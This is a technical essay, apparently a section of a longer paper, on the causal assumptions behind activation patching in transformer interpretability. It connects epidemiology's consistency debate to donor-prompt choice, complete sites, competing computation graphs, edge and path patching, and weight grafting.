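$X_1$ causes $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ causes $X_2$. Let $\bar X$ be the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\bar Y$ the average of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Does $\bar X$ affect $\bar Y$?

To raise $\bar X$ by $\Delta$, one can add $2\Delta + c$ to $X_1$ and $-c$ to $X_2$, for any number $c$. (The paper has $\Delta + c$, which raises the average by only half of $\Delta$.) $Y_1$ changes along with $X_1$, while $Y_2$ stays where it was, so $\bar Y$ rises by $\Delta + c/2$. Since $c$ is arbitrary, the effect can be anything. These are four ways of raising $\bar X$ by one:

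| Added to $X_1$ | Added to $X_2$ | Change in $\bar X$ | Change in $\bar Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The same happens in the other direction, where raising $\bar Y$ through $Y_2$ raises $\bar X$ but raising it through $Y_1$ doesn't. A researcher who can intervene only on $X_1$ and $Y_1$ will report that $\bar X$ causes $\bar Y$, and one who can intervene only on $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will report that $\bar Y$ causes $\bar X$. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction depends on which actions are available, not on the system alone. This seems right for the averages, but the two underlying equations hold whichever actions are available.

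In a transformer, later layers can't affect earlier ones, so the direction of causation is clear for a patch at one site. But it can be unclear for a variable that spans layers. The attention module in layer 5 affects the MLP block in layer 5, which affects the attention module in layer 6. If a researcher averages one quantity over all the attention modules and another over all the MLP blocks, either average can look like the cause of the other, depending on which layers the patch changes.

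### Obesity and Pearl's reply

Hernán and Taubman argued in 2008 that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. Such studies don't specify a method for changing a person's body mass index (BMI), and different methods, such as exercise and liposuction, could lead to different death rates at the same BMI. Hernán still holds that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question, and develops the view in *Does water kill?* (2016). The question in that title has the same defect, since people die both from inhaling water and from having none to drink.

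*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that high blood pressure, high cholesterol and the BRCA1 gene variant are also states. If states can't be causes, epidemiologists can study only the effects of interventions, not the causes of disease.

Judea Pearl's more basic objection, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010), is that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, so it can't fail. He says side effects of a treatment belong in the causal model, as extra arrows or equations. The proof is short for structural models, in which an equation determines each variable. $Y_x(u)$ is the value of $Y$ in case $u$ when the constant $x$ replaces the equation for $X$. If $X$ already equals $x$ in case $u$, this substitution changes no values, so $Y_x(u) = Y(u)$. The theorem applies directly to neural networks. If a researcher patches a site with the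 value saved from the same run, the output stays the same, apart from rounding.

Pearl (2018) applies this to Hernán and Taubman's case in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. On Pearl's account, the effect of obesity is what would happen if nature set a person's obesity to some level and left everything else intact, and this effect doesn't depend on diet or exercise. Pearl compares obesity to the pressure of a gas. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

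Pearl argues that if dieting affects mortality by some route other than obesity, that is a fact about dieting and no reason to call the effect of obesity undefined. This answers the worry about side effects. But Pearl also grants that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which should ideally be represented as a vector of many factors, and it is the effect of this vector that he defends. Many different vectors share a BMI of 30, so "set BMI to 30" means "set the vector to this value, or that one, or another". Pearl discusses such instructions in the same article, with the example "paint the wall red or blue", and says that they give a range of values rather than a unique one unless one adds further assumptions. Pearl's theorem therefore doesn't remove the problem that Hernán and Taubman raised when the variable itself is ambiguous.

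The gas example works because a given pressure affects the tyre in the same way however it was produced. This property, called treatment-variation irrelevance, holds for tyres but not for total cholesterol.

### Versions that nobody recorded

Researchers can't compare versions if they don't know which one each person received. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with invented data about golfers on a short hole. Of those who use a putter for their second shot, 10% finish the hole in two strokes or fewer, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. Players mostly putt when the ball is already on the green, so the ball's position is a version of the treatment "putts". The way the ball lies in the grass and the golfer's state of mind are also versions, but they are much harder to record.

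Let $r_{i|1}$ be golfer $i$'s chance of success when they putt of their own accord, and $r_i(1)$ their chance when somebody makes them putt. Write $r_{i|0}$ and $r_i(0)$ for the same chances with an iron. The bias for one golfer is

$$K_i = \big(r_{i|1} - r_i(1)\big) - \big(r_{i|0} - r_i(0)\big),$$

and $K$ is the average over golfers. Knaeble and colleagues first allow for the possibility that better golfers putt more often. Under their assumptions about how predictable the shots are, this still leaves a difference of between 0.05 and 0.43 in the chance of success, so skill can't explain all of it. To get the causal effect, the researcher then subtracts $K$, which has to come from knowledge of golf because the data don't contain it. Knaeble and colleagues add that the bias can remain even in a large randomised trial if the experimental control and blinding are inadequate.

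A researcher who patches a network can rerun the same recipient prompt with as many donors as they like, and so can observe $Y_j(a,k)$ directly for every version they think of. This is not possible in surgery, where each patient has one operation by one surgeon and nobody observes what the other surgeons would have achieved.

### Donor prompts as versions

The claim that a head's name information caused the answer is about a label, such as "John is the repeated name", but the patch writes a vector. Each donor prompt with that label supplies a version of the treatment. The claim requires $Y_r(a,k)$, the logit difference when recipient $r$ receives the value from donor $k$ with label $a$, to be the same for every such donor. Pearl's theorem guarantees consistency for the vector, but no theorem guarantees that the choice among donors with the same label is irrelevant.

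*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) defines causal macro-variables in a way that fits this case, although it applies the definition to images and neural recordings. Each value of a macro-variable is a class of detailed states that all have the same effects, and setting the macro-variable to that value means putting the system into any state in the class. In the paper's simulation, a horizontal bar in an image makes a group of neurons fire together with probability 0.8, wherever the bar is. "Contains a horizontal bar" is therefore a sound causal variable, even though it omits the bar's exact location. If we treat saved vectors as the detailed states, a label is a sound causal variable only if all the donors that share it have the same effect.

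An invented example shows how this can fail in the indirect-object task. Suppose a head in layer 7 or 8 writes two signals at the final position, one for which name the sentence repeats and one for whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Both signals affect which name later heads avoid. The name signal moves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" up or down by 2, and the order signal moves it by 1.5.

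The recipient is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for". Both signals count against "Mary", so the logit difference is −3.5. Now take two donors that both repeat John:

- One begins "When John and Mary". Its signals are "avoid John" and "avoid the first name". In the recipient the first name is John, so both signals favour "Mary" and the logit difference becomes 3.5. On the scale from zero to one, the effect is 1.
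- The other begins "When Mary and John". Its signals are "avoid John" and "avoid the second name". In the recipient the second name is Mary, so the signals conflict and the logit difference is only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The effect is 4/7, or about 0.57.

If the recipient begins "When Mary and John" instead, the two donors trade places:

| Recipient begins | Donor begins "John and Mary" | Donor begins "Mary and John" |
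|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "Mary and John" | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The usual design pairs each recipient with a donor that differs only in the repeated name. Changing the repeated name also changes whether that name came first or second. Here that design would always find an effect of 1, and the researcher would credit all of it to name information, even though some of it is due to order. Averaging over the two recipients doesn't reveal the problem, since each donor has a mean effect of 0.79. The donors' effects visibly differ only when several donors are patched into the same recipient.

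### Several donors per label

Obesity researchers have proposed much the same check for weight loss. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes Yanovski and colleagues, who suggest randomly assigning people to several programmes that cause weight loss by different mechanisms. If health improves by a similar amount in all of them, there is a stronger case that the weight loss itself caused the improvement.

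For patching, this means choosing several donors for each label that differ in everything else the task allows, such as the sentence template, the order of the names and the other name. The researcher patches each donor into the same recipient and reports the spread of the effects as well as the mean. Some donors should have the recipient's own label. Patching the recipient's own value back in changes nothing, so if only the label matters, patching in a value from another prompt with that label should change nothing either. The same-rule donors in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* are such a control.

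*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* describes consistency as allowing different versions of an exposure, as long as they make no meaningful difference to its effect. If a label's mean effect is 0.8, a claim about the label is probably fine when individual donors' effects range from 0.75 to 0.85, but not when they range from 0.2 to 1.4.

If the effects vary widely across donors, the researcher has the same two options as with surgeons. One is to split the label, for example into "John is the repeated name and came first" and "John is the repeated name and came second", and test the narrower labels in the same way. The other is to report the mean as the average effect for a particular set of donors and describe how the set was chosen. Another team using different donors may then get a different mean without either team having made an error.

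Ablation needs this check as well, because zero, mean and resample ablation are three versions of "removing the head's contribution".

A narrow spread of effects across donors is evidence only about the donors tested. If they all share one sentence template, the experiment hasn't tested versions of the treatment that differ in anything the template holds constant. The result is also specific to the outcome measured. Two donors can produce the same logit difference between "Mary" and "John" but have different effects on the probability of "the".

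## The view that the network's own graph supplies the variables

Donors that share a label can have different effects because many vectors fit the label. Specifying the vector itself removes this ambiguity, since it is a list of exact numbers. Much patching practice relies on this precision, usually without argument, by treating the values that the network computes as the variables and the computation graph that connects them as the causal graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this treatment standard in mechanistic interpretability.

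The case for this view is strong because a researcher who has a model's weights knows every equation in the network and can write any value at any site. An epidemiologist, by contrast, doesn't know the equations that connect obesity to death and can't set a person's weight without choosing a method. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, say that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. Unlike weather, brains or economies, a network lets researchers measure and manipulate its smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". According to *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), treating a network as a causal model gives interventions on a deterministic computation a meaning, but doesn't imply that the network has discovered real-world causes.

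### When a vector's history makes no difference

Split the network at a site. Let $h$ be the value there, $F$ the computation that produces it from the prompt $x$, and $s$ everything else from the prompt or the earlier computation that later steps still use. If $G$ is the rest of the network, the output is

$$y = G(h, s), \qquad h = F(x).$$

Call the site complete if there is no such $s$, so that $y = G(h)$. Now suppose a researcher sets $h$ to $h^*$. The output is $G(h^*)$, and $F$ no longer appears in the expression. Another prompt, a patch in an earlier layer or a random number generator could have produced $h^*$, and the output would be the same. For every recipient $r$ and any two ways $k$ and $k'$ of producing $h^*$,

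$$Y_r(h^*, k) = Y_r(h^*, k') = G(h^*).$$

This is treatment-variation irrelevance, and for a complete vector it holds exactly. Pearl's theorem supplies the rest of the consistency assumption.

In a standard transformer, the residual stream vectors at all positions after any one layer form a complete site. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this by induction in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. The next layer's queries, keys and values are fixed functions of those vectors, so that layer's output is too, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. They also tested this by patching activations from a donor prompt, "What is the capital of Australia?", into a recipient prompt, "What language is spoken in France?" Patching any one of SmolLM2-135M's 30 layers made the output probabilities match the donor's exactly, and the model answered "Canberra". The match was also exact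 for each of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers.

A complete patch therefore reveals very little about how a model works. Its effect is 1 at every layer, and would also be 1 in a model that had learned something quite different. Researchers learn more from incomplete sites, such as one head or one position, where the guarantee is weaker. Overwriting $h$ in recipient $r$ gives $G(h^*, s_r)$, where $s_r$ is the recipient's value of everything that bypasses the site. How the donor run produced $h^*$ still makes no difference, because the patch copies only $h^*$. But a patch further upstream might produce the same $h^*$ at the site while also changing $s$, which could change the output. The experiment supports a claim about writing $h^*$ at this site while $s$ stays at $s_r$, but not about every case in which the site holds $h^*$.

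### Routes around the site

Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work changed its internal record of the board by editing the vector at the last position. Editing one layer worked, but editing several worked better. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) attributes this to the unedited positions, which still carried information about the real board into later layers.

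Even a patch at all positions is complete only for the next token. To generate a second token, the model runs the first through its early layers, where that token attends to keys and values from the recipient's prompt that a patch in a later layer did not change.

Some recent architectures have further routes for information to enter. In Qwen3-VL, which takes video as well as text, image features enter again inside each of the first three layers. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shuffles a video's frames, then restores activations from the unshuffled run. It notes that patching the input to the first layer doesn't prevent shuffled features from re-entering in the next two.

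Attention Residuals, a design the Kimi Team published in 2026, drops the running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer instead takes a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs. If a researcher overwrites one layer's input, later layers can still read the recipient's earlier outputs directly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses a variant of this design, in which each layer mixes sums over blocks of layers. A complete site in such a model must include the token embeddings, the sum for every finished block and the sum in progress.

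Other models keep several residual streams in parallel. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines a model with four. Patching most of them had little effect or an effect that shrank with depth, but stream 2 remained sensitive to patching well into the middle layers. A complete intervention site in this model contains all four streams.

The derivation also applies only to vectors. It doesn't guarantee claims about a label such as "the name John", because the graph doesn't determine which vectors the label covers.

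### From coarse sites to fine ones

If every site is a legitimate variable, the choice between sites depends largely on how much work each one takes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse sites such as the residual stream, then moving to finer ones, and finally using path patching (their name for edge patching) to test which components interact.

Patching whole modules first, then only the heads and neurons inside the modules that matter, can greatly reduce the number of runs. With a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, patching every head and every neuron at every position takes 555,120 runs, while patching each attention module and each MLP block at every position takes 360. If five attention outputs and five MLP outputs turn out to matter, 60 heads and 15,360 neurons are left to test, which brings the total to 15,780 runs, about a thirty-fifth of the full sweep. The reduction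 is even greater for connections, since the model's 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in different layers but ten heads form at most 45. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Recent studies still work from coarse sites to fine ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model adds numbers to concepts such as days of the week, begins with what it calls coarse localization. Patching the residual stream at the input day's position stops working after about layer 17, which suggests that the model copies the day to the last position in layer 18. The same patches can't isolate the day at the last position, probably because the number to be added is already there. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) goes from positions to heads to edges in Gemma-2 2B. It could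 have started with edges, but the coarse stages made it possible to interpret all the edges between two positions together. *K-MSHC* (2025) ablates windows of neighbouring layers and then searches for heads only in the layers that mattered, because testing every subset of heads is infeasible.

Researchers can also screen sites with a fast approximation and run exact patching only on the promising ones, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Kramár and colleagues found that gradient-based screening misses some important sites. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts almost no change even when the donor's query would move the attention elsewhere. To fix this, they recompute the softmax for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after it. They also patch random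 subsets of the low-ranked sites to get a statistical bound on the effects the screen may have missed.

A coarse-to-fine search skips the parts of any coarse site that had no effect when patched, which can miss parts whose effects cancel out. Running each patch in both directions, restoring and destroying, protects against missing a part that has a backup or needs a partner, but not against cancellation.

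The search can also go wrong after a positive coarse result. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, first restores the residual stream at each layer and token, then patches heads in layer 14. A single head's output has almost no effect while the rest of the stream is still corrupted, so the study also restores the stream from layer 13 at the same position and reports the effect of that restoration alone as a baseline. Without the layer 13 restoration, a researcher might have concluded that no head in layer 14 mattered.

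Using a method other than patching for the first stage has its own risks. *APP* (2025) tried pruning, which removes components that seem unimportant, as a quick substitute for path patching, but an existing pruning method often removed heads that the indirect-object task needs. *APP* therefore uses a modified method that compares contrasting prompts, and only to narrow the search before patching begins. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) avoids separate stages by selecting blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimisation, on the grounds that much of the meaningful computation seems to happen below the level of heads and MLP blocks. The result no longer depends on an earlier null result, though it does depend on how the optimisation trades off components of different sizes.

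### A causal model without noise

Reber (2026), in *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, argues that no formalism can validate a choice of variables, and raises a more formal objection in a footnote. Structural causal models require random noise from outside the model, but neural networks are deterministic. Reber argues that a network therefore has no well-formed causal model without an extension such as the constraints that Beckers and colleagues propose.

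The usual reply treats the input as the only random variable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a small network as a chain in which the input $X$ determines the first layer's activations, these determine the second layer's, and those determine the output. $X$ is exogenous, meaning the causal model takes it as given, and it is random because the researcher draws prompts from some distribution. The prompt and the intervention together determine every other value. Geiger and colleagues define causal models without probability.

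This reply succeeds because the equations in Pearl's framework are also deterministic. The randomness comes from the exogenous variables, which needn't include a separate noise term for every equation. Determinism is even an advantage, because to work out what would have happened in a particular case, a researcher normally has to infer that case's unobserved noise. In a network, the prompt takes the place of that noise, and the researcher already has it. The constraints solve a different problem, how to put a whole and its parts in one model, which arises with or without noise.

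The reply does make every average effect depend on a distribution of prompts, so Asiaee asks researchers to state the distribution and report the uncertainty from sampling it. For an effect between 0 and 1, the paper's bound implies that 738 independently drawn prompt pairs, with the number fixed in advance, are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

### One function, several graphs

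A more serious difficulty is that a network doesn't have just one graph. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe three ways to draw the same transformer. The residual graph connects each module to the running sum. The factorised graph has a separate edge from each module to every later one. The "treeified" graph has a separate branch for every path from input to output. If each attention module and each MLP block in GPT-2 small counts as one unit, the graphs offer very different numbers of sites:

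| Graph | What a patch replaces | Sites in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | One module's output | 24 |
| Factorised | What one unit sends to one later unit, including the embedding and the final output | 325 |
| Treeified | The signal along one whole path | 16,777,216 |

Suppose module A adds 2 to the output directly, and module B reads A's contribution and subtracts half of it from the output. In the residual graph, A has a single effect of 2 − 1 = 1. In the factorised graph, A's edge to the output has an effect of 2 and its edge to B has an effect of −1. All three numbers are correct, and they are consistent because patching A's output amounts to patching both edges at once. A researcher can answer this objection by specifying the graph, but the network's function doesn't determine which graph to choose.

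Weights can also change without any change in the output. A head's attention score depends on its query and key only through their product,

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j.$$

Qasim and colleagues use this merged form, leaving aside position encodings. A program that stores the merged matrix computes the same scores without computing a query or a key. A program can also keep the two matrices and rotate both, which changes every number in the query and key but none of the scores.

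Take a query of length two and ignore the scaling. The recipient's query is (2, 0), the donor's is (0, 2) and the key is (1, 3), so the scores are 2 and 6. After a rotation of the axes by 45 degrees, the recipient's query is (√2, −√2), the donor's is (√2, √2) and the key is (2√2, √2). The scores are still 2 and 6, but patches on single numbers now give different results:

| Patched part of the query | Score, original axes | Score, rotated axes |
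|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 2 |
| Second number | 8 | 6 |
| Both numbers | 6 | 6 |

On the original axes, patching the first number seems to matter, and patching the second overshoots the donor's score. On the rotated axes, patching the first has no effect, and patching the second accounts for the whole difference. Geiger and colleagues use the term "bijective translation" for a change of variables that keeps every detail, and their theory uses such translations to patch quantities spread over many neurons.

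A defender of the view can reply that whole vectors survive these rewritings. Patching the full query has the same effect whichever axes are used, and in the merged program one can reproduce that effect by substituting the donor's $x_i$ only on the left side of the product. Some single numbers also survive, because the softmax acts on individual attention scores and the MLP's activation function acts on individual neurons. Rotating either would generally change what the network computes. The graph therefore favours some variables over others, but it gives no special status to single coordinates of a query or key, and little reason to prefer heads to layers or edges to nodes.

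*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that to treat a computational model as a causal one, a researcher needs "some way to carve the model into natural causal variables" and has to decide what counts as intervening on them. Finding out which parts affect which doesn't identify the variables or settle what counts as an intervention. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture. A network with random weights has the same graph as a trained one, and patches on it are just as exact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison.

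## The view that finer sites give cleaner interventions

Many researchers prefer patching edges to patching nodes because a node patch affects every later component at once, though the computation graph itself gives little reason for the preference. The effect of a node patch may reach the answer directly, through one later head, or through a dozen, and the researcher gets a single number for all these routes combined. An edge patch changes what one component receives and leaves the other routes alone. In Woodward's terms, a patch on component A is fat-handed as a test of the claim that A acts through component B, because it also affects the output by routes that avoid B.

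### Mediation and amplification

Take three components, A, B and C, where C is the output. A is 0 in the recipient run and 1 in the donor run, and B copies A. The components could be connected in either of two ways:

- Under mediation, A affects C only through B, so $C = 3B$.
- Under amplification, A affects C directly and B strengthens the signal, so $C = A + 2B$.

In both circuits, C is 0 in the recipient run and 3 in the donor run.

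| Value copied from the donor run | Change in C, mediation | Change in C, amplification |
|---|---|---|
| A's output | 3 | 3 |
| B's output | 3 | 2 |
| Only what A sends to C | 0 | 1 |
| Only what A sends to B | 3 | 2 |

Patching A or B as a node changes C in both circuits, so finding that both components matter doesn't favour either circuit. Patching the edge from A to C distinguishes the circuits, because that edge has an effect only under amplification.

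For this example, Heimersheim and Nanda's claim that node patching can't distinguish the two circuits is slightly too strong, since patching B changes C by 3 under mediation and 2 under amplification. This difference disappears if we add a component D that also goes from 0 to 1, with $C = 3B + D$ under mediation and $B = A + D/2$ under amplification. Patching A, B or D alone then changes C by 3, 3 or 1 in both circuits, but patching the edge from A to C still changes C by 0 under mediation and 1 under amplification.

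A researcher could get the same answer by patching A and holding B at its recipient value. An edge patch is therefore a node patch plus a freeze on whatever would carry the effect elsewhere. Descriptions of node patching don't always make clear whether other components are frozen. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on patching to decide which attention heads a language model can replace with a more efficient kind, describes activation patching as a measure of a component's direct effect, with all other components at their original values. In the usual procedure, later components recompute, so the result is the total effect. For A under amplification, the total effect is 3 and the direct effect is 1.

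### Patching an edge

Wang and colleagues introduced a procedure for measuring how one attention head, the sender, affects another component, the receiver:

1. Run the donor and recipient prompts and save the activations from both.
2. Run the recipient prompt with the sender's output from the donor run, and freeze every other head at its recipient value. Save the value that the receiver would compute from this mixture.
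3. Run the recipient prompt once more with nothing altered except the receiver, which gets the saved value. Everything after it recomputes.

The receiver can be as narrow as one head's queries. Wang and colleagues used receivers this narrow to show that the heads in layers 7 and 8 act specifically on the name movers' queries. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the patch measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

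Step 2 freezes only the attention heads. MLP blocks and normalisation steps are recomputed, so the sender's signal can still reach the receiver through an MLP block. Wang and colleagues therefore measure several routes that avoid other heads as one connection. A researcher who also froze the MLP blocks could get a different number for what looks like the same edge.

### Patching a whole path

Wang and colleagues call their procedure path patching, but it controls the route only as far as the receiver, after which the effect spreads along every later route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to complete routes from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. If $a = f_0(x) + x$, the network's output is $f_1(a) + a$. The method has four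 steps:

1. Write the output out in full, with a separate copy of the input for each route:
$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$
With the same prompt in all four places, this is the ordinary network.
2. State which paths matter. If the hypothesis is that $f_1$ makes no use of $f_0$'s output, the path from $x_3$ doesn't matter and the other three may.
3. Put the recipient prompt into the copies for the paths that matter and the donor prompt into the rest.
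4. Compare the output with that of the ordinary network. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input, and $x$ is 1 in the recipient and 0 in the donor. The ordinary output is 3(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only $x_3$ to 0 gives 3(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6, so the hypothesis is wrong. Patching $f_0$ as a node would lower the output to 4, because it would also remove $f_0$'s direct contribution.

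Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Sally" more likely to follow the next "Aunt". On the standard account, an earlier head marks "Sally" as the word that came after "Aunt", and the induction head uses this mark to find "Sally" and copy it. In a two-layer model with two induction heads, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss, where 0% is no better than treating the heads as irrelevant. Adding the paths that run through other first-layer heads at the same positions raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads use a few more preceding words raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also seemed to copy words that are generally likely to recur, whatever comes before them, and adding the paths for this raised the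 figure to 73.5%.

This is good evidence for the narrow view because every version of the hypothesis includes the same two induction heads. A claim that only named those heads would have been the same at 28.2% as at 73.5%.

Another experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gives this view weaker support. They say that path patching is more precisely targeted than adding noise to the input or zeroing heads, and they compare the methods on GPT-2's completions of "The organization estimates that [N]-". With noise, the probability that the model continued with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for another. Copying in values from a prompt with a different number left the probability at about 88%. But the researchers patched all the paths through a head together, which amounts to patching the node. The extra precision came from a better choice of donor and would have been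 available with coarser sites.

A set of paths can also pass the test without being the whole mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes most of these components will reproduce the output perfectly, even though the components it leaves out do the same thing.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also don't always prefer the narrower result. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$ on the prompts studied, the direct path and the path through $f_0$ each have a large effect when patched alone, but the effects cancel when the paths are patched together. They consider the pair unimportant on those prompts, and they use one donor prompt for all the patched paths partly so that such effects can cancel. This seems sensible for predicting the output, but a researcher who wants to know what $f_0$ does would need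 the separate effects.

### Too many paths to test

GPT-2 small's treeified graph has about 17 million paths because a signal can go through or around each of the model's 24 modules. Counting each attention head separately gives 13 options per attention layer (12 heads or none) and 2 per MLP block, for a total of $26^{12}$ paths, or about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$, even before distinguishing token positions. Patching them one by one at a thousand runs a second would take about three million years. Edges are much less of a problem because their number grows more slowly. Doubling the number of layers in GPT-2 small would increase the number of edges between modules from 325 to 1,225, and the number of paths through modules from 17 million to 281 trillion.

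Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by never testing paths one at a time. A hypothesis sorts all the paths into two groups, and their software computes any repeated term once. The hard part is then thinking of a good hypothesis, which they describe as labour-intensive. The alternative is to patch edges instead of paths and approximate their effects. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes edge attribution patching, which extends attribution patching to edges. Edges are a compromise even when the estimates are good, because an edge patch still mixes all the routes that follow the receiver. Node-level and edge-level circuits for the same task can also differ in faithfulness.

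### Choosing what to freeze

An edge patch depends on a freeze, so the researcher has to decide which operations to freeze. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model, and froze different operations from Wang and colleagues. They replaced the MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of features, which are units that are mostly inactive on any given prompt and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They froze all the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on the prompt under study.

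With constant attention weights, a head's output

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Normalisation is also linear if the divisor is constant. The total input to a feature $t$ is then exactly

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a constant for that prompt. (The sum also includes the token embeddings and some error terms.) Each direct effect therefore has a definite size that doesn't depend on the other effects, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature applies to its input.

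The exactness applies only to the rewritten model. Its error terms make its values match the original's on the unaltered prompt, but the two models can respond differently once a researcher changes something. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of such changes reasonably well a few layers after the change, but much less well many layers after it.

Freezing the attention weights also hides any effect that works by changing them. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a position with value 1 and 0.2 on a position with value 0, so its output is 0.8. A new feature raises the first value to 2 but also changes the key at that position, which lowers the head's weight on it to 0.5. The output rises to 1.0, an increase of 0.2. With the weights frozen, it would rise to 1.6, an increase of 0.8. The frozen calculation is correct for fixed weights, but it overstates the feature's total effect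 fourfold.

In some tasks, the main thing to explain is why the model attended where it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", Ameisen and colleagues' graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They also held attention patterns fixed in the experiments that checked the graphs, so those experiments couldn't have revealed the missing effects.

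In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recovered part of what the freeze had hidden. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so when the vectors behind both are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, which can be ranked by size. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one important feature on the key side represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature at "Sally" only where selected heads compute their attention scores, and left it in place where those heads read their values. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. Patching the whole vector at "Sally" could not have separated the feature's effect on where the heads attend from its effect on what they copy.

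The intervention required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many to get the same effect, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. The number of heads that seem responsible therefore depends on what the researcher freezes.

Kamath and colleagues also faced the path problem, because the number of chains of attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They placed features at every layer, so each connection spans one layer and contains at most one head. The drawback is that effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear. Their method also explains individual attention scores better than it explains the competition between positions that the softmax creates. The more recent paper *Finding Interpretable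 Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals that cause each head to attend where it does from a single forward pass, without a substitute model or patching.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, make the most direct case that activation patching isn't precise enough. They studied pretrained models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on new facts. Copying the residual stream at the last token from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one might make the pretrained model give the right answer. But that result wouldn't show whether the last few layers retrieved the fact or received it from an earlier position and passed it on, because the patch overwrites everything that had already flowed into that site.

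The problem remains if the researcher patches a single component. Let the component compute $f_A$ from input $x_A$ in the pretrained model, and $f_B$ from input $x_B$ in the fine-tuned one. Patching its output makes a change of

$$f_B(x_B) - f_A(x_A) = \big[f_B(x_A) - f_A(x_A)\big] + \big[f_B(x_B) - f_B(x_A)\big].$$

The first bracket comes from the component's new weights, and the second comes from information that reached it from elsewhere. Suppose the pretrained component doubles an input of 1, and the patch raises its output from 2 to 6. The fine-tuned component may multiply the same input by 6, or it may still double its input but now receive a 3. The patch has the same effect in both cases.

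Dynamic weight grafting, which Nief and colleagues propose as an alternative, isolates the first bracket. The pretrained model processes the prompt one token at a time. The researcher replaces the weights of chosen components with their fine-tuned weights before each token and restores the original weights afterward. Later positions can attend to the keys and values that the grafted weights produced. In the example, the graft raises the output to 6 if the component learned to multiply by 6 and has no effect if it still doubles its input.

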